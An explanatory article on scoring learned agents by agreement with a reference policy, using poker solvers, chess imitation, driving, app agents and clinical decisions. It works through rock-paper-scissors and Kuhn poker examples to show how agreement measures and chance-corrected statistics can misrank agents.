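# Benchmarking Learned Agents by Agreement with a Reference Policy: When the Score Measures the Wrong Thing

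## Scoring an agent by its agreement with a reference

Agreement scoring evaluates a learned agent, which is a program trained to choose actions. The evaluator presents the agent with a set of situations and measures how closely its choices match those of a trusted decision-maker, such as a game-solving program, a human driver or a doctor. Researchers use the method for game-playing programs, self-driving cars, software assistants and medical decision aids. Letting the agent act and observing the results is a more direct test, but it is often slow or expensive, and in medicine it can be dangerous.

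*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 11,000 situations from Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The correct answer for each situation comes from a solver, a program that computes strategies opponents cannot exploit. Suppose the shared cards are the ace and king of hearts, the eight of diamonds, the three of spades and the ten of clubs, and the opponent has made a small bet. A player with a queen and a jack holds the best possible hand, and the solver's strategy is to raise. A model gets the point if it answers "raise" but not if it answers "call". Its grade is the share of the 11,000 situations in which it matches the solver, so it can be graded without playing any poker.

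A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With the ten and nine of diamonds on that same board, for example, the solver sometimes calls and sometimes folds. The reference policy, here the solver's, supplies the answers, and agreement is any score of how closely the agent's choices match it. Zhuang and colleagues kept only hands where the solver picks one action more than half the time, so they could mark each answer right or wrong. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, kept the reference's full probabilities. Three fairly small language models played five simple card, dice and board games, and the researchers logged each of the models' 1.19 million decisions with the reference policy for that decision.

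### Where evaluators use agreement, and why

Where no solver exists, people supply the reference. In self-driving research, it is often a logged human drive. The system receives the recorded sensor data, plans a path, and loses points for straying from the driver's path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this scoring as scalable and easy to reproduce. Developers of agents that operate phone apps similarly use human demonstrations. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of over 16,000 tasks that annotators carried out in Chinese apps. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and proposes an action, and a tap counts as correct if it lands inside the box the annotator drew around the right spot. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based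 Web Agents* (2026) applies a similar "step success rate" to tasks on websites.

In medicine, the reference is the clinicians' decision. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) scores a drug-dosing policy by how far its proposed doses are from those in the patient's record. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compares language models' treatment recommendations with those of a tumour board, a meeting where specialists decide a cancer patient's treatment. The models agreed with the board in roughly 60 to 70% of cases.

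Scoring by agreement is appealing partly because it grades every decision. As Kingston and colleagues point out, a poor decision in poker can still win the hand, so a win rate is weak evidence of whether an agent played well or got lucky.

Averaging out luck is also expensive. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic et al., 2026) tested fourteen language-model configurations over 5,000 hands each against a very strong poker program. This cost $5,208 and took 1,930 hours of running time, even with a statistical correction for luck that cuts the number of hands needed tenfold. The two best models lost 16 ± 3 and 17.8 ± 3.7 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the minimum bet), which is too close to rank them. Claude Opus 4.5's result had a margin of ±10.1, while a strong professional's whole edge is about 5. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave newer models detailed hand-written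 poker rules, which cut the losses considerably, to 5.7 ± 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 8.7 ± 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.7, but those two ranges still overlap.

An accuracy near 50% on 11,000 independent situations has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Zhuang and colleagues built their benchmark so that developers could recompute this accuracy after every round of training. When they checked the benchmark by match play, each pairing took 50,000 hands.

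Some tasks don't allow a direct test. Nobody can try out an experimental treatment policy on live patients, so Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies on stored intensive-care records and reported agreement with clinicians among the main results.

### Closer to the reference, therefore better

All these uses assume that the agent whose choices are closer to the reference's is the better agent. Wanjari's small study shows how unreliable that assumption can be. An existing training method produced a policy that agreed with clinicians on 68.7% of decisions, against 64.2% for the new method. The paper counts the higher figure against the old method, on the grounds that its policy had collapsed into copying the clinicians. On the last few decisions before a patient's discharge or death, the new method agreed more often, 86.4% to 75.0%, and there the paper presents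 higher agreement as an achievement. Both readings might be right, but judging them requires evidence other than the agreement score.

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show exactly what "closer" and "better" can mean. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner of each round gains one point and the loser loses one. A player who always throws rock can be beaten by throwing paper. A player who throws each of the three at random, a third of the time, is using a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. No strategy beats this one on average, because whatever the opponent throws will win, lose and tie equally often. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium.

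The best response to a strategy is whatever earns the most against it, so the best response to always-rock is paper. Exploitability is how far a strategy's result against its best response falls below the game's value under perfect play, which here is zero. Always-rock has an exploitability of one point a round, and the even mixture has none. The same definitions apply to poker, but the game is so large that finding a best response can take heavy computation. Poker players use the term GTO, or game-theory optimal, for play that approximates a Nash equilibrium.

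Zhuang and colleagues describe a case in which player A always throws rock and player B throws rock half the time and scissors half the time. B is closer to the equilibrium, which is to throw each move a third of the time. Matching it would mean moving a third of B's probability and two thirds of A's. Yet B loses half its rounds against A and never wins one. B is less exploitable, since the best response to B (always rock) earns half a point a round and the best response to A earns a full point. B is therefore safer against a perfect opponent but worse against A, so anyone who reports that B is "better" has to specify the measure.

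An agent can agree perfectly with an equilibrium and still fail to beat a weak opponent. Zhuang and colleagues write that GTO play is sufficient for winning against any imperfect strategy, but rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. Its equilibrium, an even mixture of the three throws, only breaks even against a player who always throws rock. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) pitted 43 programs, most of them old competition entries, against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. The even mixture averaged zero points a match. The strongest entry, Greenberg, which predicts an opponent's next throw from the history of play, averaged 288, and no program beat it by more than about 4 points a match. A score based on agreement with the equilibrium would nevertheless rank the even mixture first.

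However, comparing policies is better than playing the reference for finding sensible actions that an agent takes too often or too rarely. Provost and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain why their own matches can reveal actions that lose money against an equilibrium opponent, but not this kind of mistake. Every throw is worth zero against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, so an agent that always plays rock breaks even however long it plays. Comparing its probabilities with the reference's makes the fault obvious.

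### Agreement as a proxy

Agreement is a proxy, a quantity that evaluators measure because it is easier to obtain than the one that matters. A good proxy needs validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. The concept of validity has a long history in psychological testing, where researchers want to measure traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the abilities of language models in the same way and describes two standard checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

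Many benchmarks come with no evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% came with any such evidence. Exact matching against a correct answer supplied at least part of the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) then ran both checks on 56 benchmarks, using the scores of 53 models. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical item explains that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong; the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy resembled their ranking on reasoning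 tests more than their ranking on other bias tests. In a subset of benchmarks with different scoring formats, a shared format also predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared subject did. Two poker benchmarks that both count matches with solver labels might therefore rank models alike because they share a format, even if neither measures which model would win at poker.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes scores that depend on chains of proxies whose validity the designers assume and never justify. The chain from agreement to quality has four links:

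1. The reference is good at the real task.
2. The measure captures what makes the reference good.
3. The tested situations are the ones that matter in use.
4. The relation between agreement and quality survives once developers train agents to raise the score.

Solvers for small games come closest to guaranteeing a good reference. The one that Kingston and colleagues used gives up at most 0.013% of the largest payoff to a perfect opponent. Nobody can calculate such a bound for a tumour board. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a systematic review, warns that agreement with a board does not imply validity, since boards differ among themselves and are influenced by time pressure and institutional habit. Boards can also be right to disagree with the software. In several of the studies the review covers, they had good reasons to overrule a recommendation that followed the guidelines, such as a patient's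 earlier reaction to a drug, which the software's input had left out.

Even with an excellent reference, agreement is a poor score if it ignores what makes the reference's choices good. A poker solver is good because it gives away very little, but a simple count of matches treats an error that loses a fraction of a chip the same as one that loses the whole stack. Guan and colleagues call a logged drive "not a universal optimum": it is what one driver did on one occasion, and other paths may have been just as safe. *GUI-Libra* (2026), on agents that operate apps and websites, describes a step with two valid actions and one bad one, where the demonstrator happened to take the first valid action. An agent that takes the demonstrated action 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time would score 60%, while an agent that always takes the other valid action would score zero despite never failing.

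The choice of situations can also skew a score. In the tumour-board study, 77 of the 107 decisions were for chemotherapy, so the agreement rate mostly reflects how models handle one kind of case. Zhuang and colleagues faced a similar problem in poker, where folding every hand would have earned close to 90%. They rebalanced the test so that each type of action is equally common. Always folding no longer scores well, but the test now has a mix of situations that no real game produces. Qu and colleagues point out that testing phone agents on recorded situations also assumes that the agent is still on the demonstrator's path. In real use, a phone agent that taps the wrong button or a driving system that drifts out of its lane faces a situation that the demonstrator never saw.

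The last link is weakest when the score is also a training signal. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test, because a field that keeps trying to improve on one benchmark will gradually select methods that suit it, as Bean and colleagues note. Training directly on the score makes it happen faster. According to *GUI-Libra*, an agent that learns to maximise its match with demonstrations can concentrate its probability on the demonstrated action and lose the alternatives it would need to recover from a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes an agent whose reward depends partly on matching the treatment the patient's oncologist chose. Clinically equivalent plans also receive substantial credit, since other treatments may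 be just as defensible, but exact agreement still receives the most.

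## Deciding what the score should stand for

Before choosing a measure, an evaluator has to settle what the score should tell people. There are four common targets, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another:

- Likeness: how closely the agent behaves like the reference.
- Expected result: how well the agent does on average in the setting where people will use it.
- Head-to-head result: how well the agent does with the reference as its opponent.
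- Worst-case result: how well the agent does against whichever opponent is hardest on it.

Agreement measures likeness directly and is only a proxy for the other three.

### When the aim is to imitate people

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to measure how closely an agent matches the reference policy. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, but amateurs still want practice partners who play like people, and teachers want to know which mistakes a student is likely to make. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) therefore tried to predict the move a human will make rather than the move a player should make. They trained nine versions of a neural network called Maia, one for each narrow rating band from 1100 to 1900, using 12 million online games per version. They then tested each version on about 500,000 positions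 from every band and counted how often it predicted the player's move.

Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, matched between 33 and 41% of human moves. Leela, a neural-network program that learns by playing itself, matched 46% at best. Maia's versions matched from 46% to almost 53%, although Stockfish and Leela at full strength play far better chess than the people Maia imitates.

Weakening a strong chess program doesn't make it play more like a human. The usual way to give amateurs a chance is to limit how many moves ahead the program looks. Amateurs can beat the resulting program, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the strongest versions of Stockfish best predicted the moves of players at almost every level. A weakened engine can win about as often as an amateur while making quite different mistakes. Strength and human likeness also conflicted in Maia. Looking ahead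 is crucial to the strength of programs like Leela, but when the researchers let Maia do it, Maia matched human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less often.

Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did. A model of an 1100-rated player should blunder where such players do, so it deserves credit for copying their errors. An evaluator who wants good chess would have to count those copied errors as failures.

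An evaluator who wants to measure likeness must still decide whose play the agent should resemble. Each version of Maia did best on players close to the level it had trained on, and the version trained on 1900-rated players had its lowest score on players rated 1100. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) tries to imitate individual players. It reports that extra training on a player's own games raised average accuracy by only 0.5%, and treats the small gain as a sign that counting matched moves is a poor way to measure style. That may be right, but the extra training may also have captured little of anyone's style, and the accuracy figure is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

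More recent work treats likeness to human play and playing strength as separate goals, each needing its own training data and test, even when one network design serves both. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on human games to make Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original Maia models predict 51.6%. The same kind of network, trained on games that a chess engine had played against itself, added over 100 points to Leela's strength on the Elo rating scale, while new releases of major engines rarely gain more than 50.

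### When the aim is a good result

For most agents, the score should stand for the expected result. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the goal of an agent among other agents as earning the most it can against the opponents it actually meets. To measure this, an evaluator has to describe those opponents and how long the agent will face them, because an agent that needs hundreds of rounds to learn an opponent's habits is little use in a short match. If there is no opponent, the evaluator has to describe the setting instead, such as the roads for a driving system or the patients for a drug-dosing policy.

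The head-to-head result is the right target when the reference is the rival. Stockfish is the perennial champion of computer chess tournaments, so the developers of a competing engine want to beat it. Monroe and colleagues report that versions of Leela with their network beat it in major competitions. An engine that copied Stockfish move for move would agree with it perfectly but could expect only an even score. Evaluators also use a strong reference as a common opponent for comparing agents, as Provost and colleagues did in their poker matches. The result is then again a proxy, for how the agents would do against other opponents.

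The worst-case result matters when opponents can study the agent and adapt, or when nobody knows who the opponents will be. Exploitability measures this result for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It is a cautious target, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that it is an incomplete measure, since sometimes the results that matter are those against a particular pool of opponents.

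### Kuhn poker and its equilibria

We can calculate all four targets by hand in a very small poker game. Kuhn designed the game in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* to be simple enough to solve completely while keeping features of real poker such as bluffing. The deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip (the ante) into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden.

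The first player either checks (passes without betting) or bets one more chip. If the first player bets, the second player can fold and lose the ante, or call by matching the bet. After a call, the higher card wins two chips from the other player. If the first player checks, the second player can check or bet. If both check, the higher card wins one chip. If the second player bets, the first player must fold or call.

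A first player with a jack can't tell whether the opponent has the queen or the king. Those two deals belong to the same information set, meaning all the game positions that a player can't tell apart when choosing. The first player has six information sets, one for each card at the start of the hand and one for each card after checking and facing a bet.

Some of the choices are easy. Nobody should call a bet with a jack, which can't win, or fold a king, which can't lose. The others require a mixed strategy. Kuhn found that the first player has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, which depend on a single number *a* that can be anything from 0 to 1/3:

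- With a jack, bet with probability *a*. This is a bluff. After checking, fold to any bet.
- With a queen, check, then call a bet with probability *a* + 1/3.
- With a king, bet with probability 3*a*. After checking, call any bet.

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which is to bluff with a jack a third of the time after a check, call a bet with a queen a third of the time, and always bet or call with a king. The value of the game is −1/18, so the first player loses an average of one chip every 18 hands. Kuhn attributes this disadvantage to having to act first.

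Suppose an evaluator uses the equilibrium with *a* = 1/3 as the reference, a choice that *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calls canonical. Agent A always takes the reference's most likely action, as would a model that perfectly learned single-answer labels of the kind Zhuang and colleagues use. Agent B plays the equilibrium with *a* = 0. The table gives the probability that each of them bets or calls.

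| First player's situation | Reference | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, start of hand: bet | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen, start of hand: bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King, start of hand: bet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Jack, facing a bet: call | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen, facing a bet: call | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| King, facing a bet: call | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest agreement score is top-1 agreement, the share of situations in which the agent's most likely action is also the reference's. Agent A matches the reference in all six situations and scores 100%. Agent B most often checks a king where the reference bets, and folds a queen where the reference calls, so it scores 4/6, or 67%.

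A finer measure is total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between actions to turn the agent's policy into the reference's. For A, the distance is 1/3 with the jack at the start and 1/3 with the queen facing a bet, so its average over the six situations is (1/3 + 1/3)/6 = 1/9. For B, the distance is 1/3 with the jack, 1 with the king at the start and 1/3 with the queen, so its average is (1/3 + 1 + 1/3)/6 = 5/18. A's average distance is less than half of B's, and both measures rank A first.

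### Playing out the six deals

The six possible deals are equally likely. The next table shows the first player's average winnings in chips for each deal, against each of two opponents. One plays the second player's equilibrium strategy. The other plays the best response to A, which is never to bluff with a jack and always to fold a queen when A bets.

| First player's card | Second player's card | A against equilibrium | A against its best response | B against equilibrium | B against the same opponent |
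|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | 4/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Queen | King | −2 | −2 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| King | Queen | 4/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | −1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Average per hand | | −1/18 | −1/6 | −1/18 | −1/18 |

When A has the queen and the opponent has the jack, the equilibrium opponent bluffs a third of the time, and A calls and wins two chips. The rest of the time, both players check and A wins one chip. A's average is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3 chips. Against an opponent who never bluffs, A wins one chip every time.

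The best response to A works because A has stopped randomising. A bets only with a king, so an opponent with a queen can fold to every bet and lose nothing extra. A always calls with a queen, so the opponent would only lose another chip by bluffing with a jack. Against this opponent, A loses 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times the 1/18 it would lose under perfect play. A's exploitability is the difference, 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9.

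An opponent can't hurt B this way. If the opponent bluffs more often with a jack, B's extra winnings with kings exactly offset its extra losses with queens. How often the opponent calls makes no difference, since B never bets first. Obvious mistakes by the opponent, such as checking a king, can only help B. So B loses no more than 1/18 on average against any opponent, and its exploitability is zero.

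B is the safer agent but scores worse on both agreement measures. The match against the equilibrium opponent doesn't distinguish them either, because A and B both lose exactly 1/18 per hand. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) gives the general rule that the first player loses 1/18 per hand if either player uses an equilibrium strategy and neither makes a dominated move (one that some alternative always equals or beats).

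### A is sometimes the better choice

As in rock-paper-scissors, the safer agent may earn less. Suppose the opponent bluffs with a jack with probability *x*, calls with a queen with probability *y*, and otherwise makes no dominated moves. Averaged over the six deals, A earns (*x* + *y* − 1)/6 chips per hand and B still loses 1/18, so A does better whenever *x* + *y* is more than 2/3. Against an opponent who always bluffs and always calls, A wins 1/6 of a chip per hand.

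Hoehn and colleagues tested learning programs against six flawed opponents, chosen at random from different regions of the second player's possible strategies. When those opponents' probabilities are put into the formula, A does better than B against four of the six and loses less on average, about 0.024 chips per hand compared with about 0.056 for B. An evaluator who expects the agent to face this group should prefer A. Agreement with the reference also ranks A first, but only by coincidence, because that score doesn't depend on the opponents. Against a group of more cautious players, B would earn more, but the agreement scores would stay the same.

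An agent that adapts to its opponent can do better than either. In the same experiments, a program that estimated the opponent's probabilities needed about 200 hands to come close to the most it could earn, even in this tiny game. Exploring loses chips, however. In matches of 50 to 400 hands, switching from exploring to exploiting at around hand 50 gave nearly the best total, so the description of the setting should include the length of the match.

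Murgoci and colleagues built a more ambitious learner, AlphaExploitem, which uses earlier hands to adapt to its opponent. They tested it on Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Against the eight weak opponents it had trained with, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.41 for an equilibrium strategy. A player who knew each opponent's strategy could have averaged about 1.53. Against twelve opponents it had never met, AlphaExploitem won 1.16 and the equilibrium strategy won 0.53. AlphaExploitem won more by departing from the equilibrium strategy, but those departures would lower its score on a benchmark that measured agreement with that strategy.

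To check that AlphaExploitem hadn't become unsound, Murgoci and colleagues played it against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even. This is weak evidence about the worst case, because agent A would get a perfect result on the same test in Kuhn poker and still lose heavily to an opponent who had figured out its strategy.

### Disagreeing with one equilibrium by playing another

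B's low agreement comes entirely from following a different equilibrium. The reference bets its kings to draw a call from a queen, while B checks its kings to draw a bluff from a jack. Each play fits the rest of its strategy, and both strategies guarantee the same −1/18. The disagreement is harmless to anyone concerned with the worst case, but the agreement score counts it as error. Kingston and colleagues, whose five games include Kuhn poker, acknowledge that distance from a single equilibrium ignores the others and penalises equally good actions, so they interpret it as deviation from a reference and not as lost value.

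In Kuhn poker, an evaluator can fix this by measuring each agent's distance to the nearest equilibrium, because the whole family of equilibria is known. B is an equilibrium, so its distance falls from 5/18 to zero. The equilibrium nearest to A is the original reference, so A's distance stays at 1/9, and B now comes first. In a large game, a solver usually supplies only one equilibrium, so the evaluator can't compare agents against the others.

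A slight change in the stakes can change which equilibrium becomes the reference. Kuhn also solved versions of the game in which the bet is a different size from the ante. When the bet is slightly smaller, the first player has only one equilibrium strategy, which always bets a king and bluffs with a jack nearly a third of the time, much like the reference here. When the bet is slightly larger, the first player's only equilibrium strategy never bets at the start of a hand, much like B, so B would look like the correct policy.

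Equally safe equilibria can earn different amounts from weak players. Against an opponent who never bets and always folds to a bet, an equilibrium first player wins 2*a*/3 chips per hand. The reference wins 2/9 and B wins nothing, while a player who bet every hand would win 1. Researchers can also easily lose track of which value of *a* they used. Murgoci and colleagues say they use *a* = 1/3, but the winnings they report for the first player against this opponent, 0.067 chips per hand, fit *a* = 0.1.

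The choice of equilibrium also affects how much an agent can learn about its opponent. Hoehn and colleagues had their program play various equilibrium strategies while it studied its opponent, and it won more in total with those that bet kings more than about 70% of the time. B never bets first, so it never finds out how often the opponent would call. Someone who wants an agent that can learn to exploit weak players has good reason to prefer the reference to B, even though the two are equally safe.

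## Choosing an agreement measure and its baselines

An evaluator needs a formula to score how closely an agent agrees with the reference, and the common formulas can rank the same agents in opposite orders. For example, a poker player facing a bet can fold, call or raise. The reference never folds, calls 40% of the time, and raises to six big blinds the other 60%. Here are three agents in the same situation.

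| | Reference | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Call | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Raise | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Size of the raise, in big blinds | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the reference takes action *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the agent takes it. The sums below run over the three actions, and a term whose first factor is a zero probability counts as zero.

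- Top-1 agreement is 1 if the action with the highest *q* also has the highest *p*, and 0 otherwise.
- Exact match is 1 only if the amount is the same too.
- Cross-entropy is −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*).
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)). Swapping the two policies gives KL(*q*‖*p*), which is usually a different number.
- Total variation distance is ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|.

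For the last three, lower is better. The table applies them to the type of action and ignores the size of the raise.

| | Agent C | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | infinite | 0.827 | 0.984 |
| KL(*p*‖*q*) | infinite | 0.154 | 0.311 |
| KL(*q*‖*p*) | 0.511 | infinite | 0.226 |
| Total variation distance | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

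Agent D comes first on three of the six measures and last or joint last on the other three.

### What each measure throws away

Top-1 agreement depends only on which action is most likely. Agent C always raises, but an agent that raised 51% of the time would get the same score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that counting right and wrong forecasts similarly can't distinguish two forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

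Often the evaluator has only one recorded action per situation. If the records came from the reference above, an agent that always raised would match 60% of them. A perfect copy of the reference would match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, because it would sometimes call when the record shows a raise and vice versa. Counting matches with a player who mixes actions therefore favours agents that don't mix. Maugin and Cazenave (2025), in *SpinGPT*, trained a language model on a professional's hands and point out that 100% agreement with a player who mixes is unattainable.

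Scoring bet amounts as well as action types can change how models rank. In the tests by Zhuang and colleagues, Llama-3 8B chose the solver's type of action slightly more often than ChatGPT 3.5 (40.0% to 39.7%), but matched both action and amount less often (26.0% to 30.0%). Exact match is also strict: if the reference raises to 6 big blinds, a raise to 6.1 fails just as a raise to 60 does. Maugin and Cazenave therefore also accept amounts within half a big blind, which raises their final model's agreement with a solver from 72% to 78%, and they report the average error in the amount. Further training, mostly on solver play, lowered the model's exact agreement with the professional from 80% to 79%, but cut its average error on his bet sizes from 0.61 to 0.30 big blinds.

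*Poker Arena* (2026) sorts an agent's bets into seven size ranges and compares how often the agent uses each range with how often a solver does. The comparison pools many hands, so an agent could use every size as often as the solver and still make its big bets with the wrong cards.

Cross-entropy equals KL(*p*‖*q*) plus an amount that depends only on how much the reference randomises, here 0.673, so the two always rank agents the same way on a given test. Cross-entropy is easier to use with recorded actions, because the evaluator can estimate it by averaging −ln *q* over them. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) show in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce recorded choices, minimises the same quantity. But a perfect copy scores 0.673 here and would score zero where the reference never randomises,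 so cross-entropies from different tests aren't comparable.

Both measures are infinite for agent C because it never calls and the reference sometimes does. One such situation makes the average over the whole test infinite. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends logarithmic scores to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, but few evaluators of poker agents do.

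KL(*q*‖*p*) is infinite for agent D because it sometimes folds when the reference never would. Ke and colleagues describe demonstrators who steer left around a tree half the time and right the other half. A learner that always goes left is safe, but its KL(*p*‖*q*) is infinite because it never goes right. A learner that spreads its choices over left, right and straight ahead has a finite KL(*p*‖*q*) but sometimes hits the tree. KL(*q*‖*p*) reverses the ranking, giving the first learner ln 2 (about 0.69) and the second infinity. So KL(*p*‖*q*) suits an evaluator who worries about options the learner misses, and KL(*q*‖*p*) suits one who worries about actions the reference would never take.

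Kingston and colleagues chose total variation distance because KL divergence could be infinite in either direction on their data. They asked language models how likely the opponent was to hold each card, and the models gave some probability to impossible cards and none to some possible ones. Replacing the zeros with a small number makes the divergence finite, but the score then depends on the number chosen. For example, agent C's KL(*p*‖*q*) would be 1.18 if it called one time in a hundred and 3.01 if it called one time in ten thousand, though the two versions would play almost identically.

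Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so no single decision can dominate an average. But it measures only how much probability has to move to match the reference policy, not which actions it moves between. Agent D's 10% of wrong folds add as much to its distance as its 10% of extra calls, even if folding loses far more chips.

### Weighting, ties and temperature

An average over situations can weight them by how often they occur, which suits an evaluator who cares about the expected result, or equally, which keeps rare situations visible. Zhuang and colleagues' test has 1,000 situations from before the first shared cards appear and 10,000 from after, yet their overall scores are close to a plain average of the scores on the two parts. On exact match, GPT-4 scores 53.6% overall, and a small Gemma model that they trained on solver play scores 51.8%. If each of the 11,000 situations counted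 equally, the scores would be 52.4% and 43.5%.

An evaluator who samples some kinds of case more heavily than others can correct for this by weighting the cases before calculating agreement. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this when it compares a clinician's verdicts on whether patients qualify for drug trials with a reference panel's. Its weights make each kind of case count in proportion to its share of the full set.

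Top-1 agreement is unreliable when the reference's two best actions are close in value. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) describes learning agents whose preferred action can keep switching where the choice hardly matters, even after they become nearly optimal. Their top-1 agreement would fluctuate while they played equally well. One remedy is to accept any action whose value is within some tolerance of the best, but a looser tolerance makes it easier to match by chance.

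A language model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its reply, and at temperature 0 it always gives the most probable one. If the reference raises 60% of the time, a model that had learned its probabilities perfectly would raise every time at temperature 0. Its top-1 agreement would still be perfect, but its total variation distance from the reference would increase from 0 to 0.4.

### Baselines to print beside a score

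In the three-action example, an agent that chooses uniformly at random has a total variation distance of 1/3 from the reference. Agent C's distance is 0.4, so by this measure it is further from the reference than random play, even though its top-1 agreement is perfect.

Always choosing the same action is a harder baseline to beat when the reference mostly chooses one action. Suppose the reference folds in 90 of 100 situations and calls in the other ten. An agent that always folds matches it 90 times. A second agent matches the reference on 85 of its folds and five of its calls, so it also scores 90, but it can partly distinguish situations where the reference folds from those where it calls.

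Cohen's kappa distinguishes these two agents by correcting for chance. It is (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*), where *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected if the agent chose actions at its overall frequencies regardless of the situation. For the agent that always folds, *E* is 0.9 and kappa is zero. For the second agent, *E* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

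*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows how much correcting for chance can matter. The study simulated a hospital department in which language-model agents discussed spinal surgery cases. When the agent in charge had no special instructions, three repeated runs all gave the same ruling in 50% of cases. Telling it to be autocratic or avoidant raised that to 85–90% but did not raise kappa. The agent now gave nearly the same ruling to every patient, so chance alone would produce 81–86% agreement.

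However, kappa can be too strict. *Whose Safety?* (2026) explains that it falls sharply when one label dominates, even if two raters almost always agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether human reviewers' comments on scientific papers were correct. The annotators agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81. AC1 may be fairer to two careful judges, but it is poor at detecting constant agents. In the folding example, the agent that always folds scores 0.89 and the one with some skill scores 0.88.

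Trivial agents also do well on tests that score outcomes. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because sometimes the right outcome is to leave the booking unchanged. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-collection test on which two leading language models scored 97.5 and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8, because the software around the models made the important decisions.

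The top of the scale also needs a baseline, and the natural one is the reference's agreement with a second, equally good reference. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, ran several solvers on Kuhn poker. One was CFR+, which plays a game against itself many times and shifts towards the actions that would have earned more. Its final strategy bluffs with a jack 6.8% of the time, while that of another solver, R-NaD, does so 18% of the time. By Kuhn's formulas, the CFR+ strategy bets a king 20% of the time and calls a bet with a queen 40% of the time, compared with 54% and 51% for the R-NaD strategy. The most likely action therefore differs in two of the first player's six situations, so two essentially equilibrium strategies have a top-1 agreement of 67%. Their average total variation distance is 0.09. An agent with those scores against either reference might be playing perfectly.

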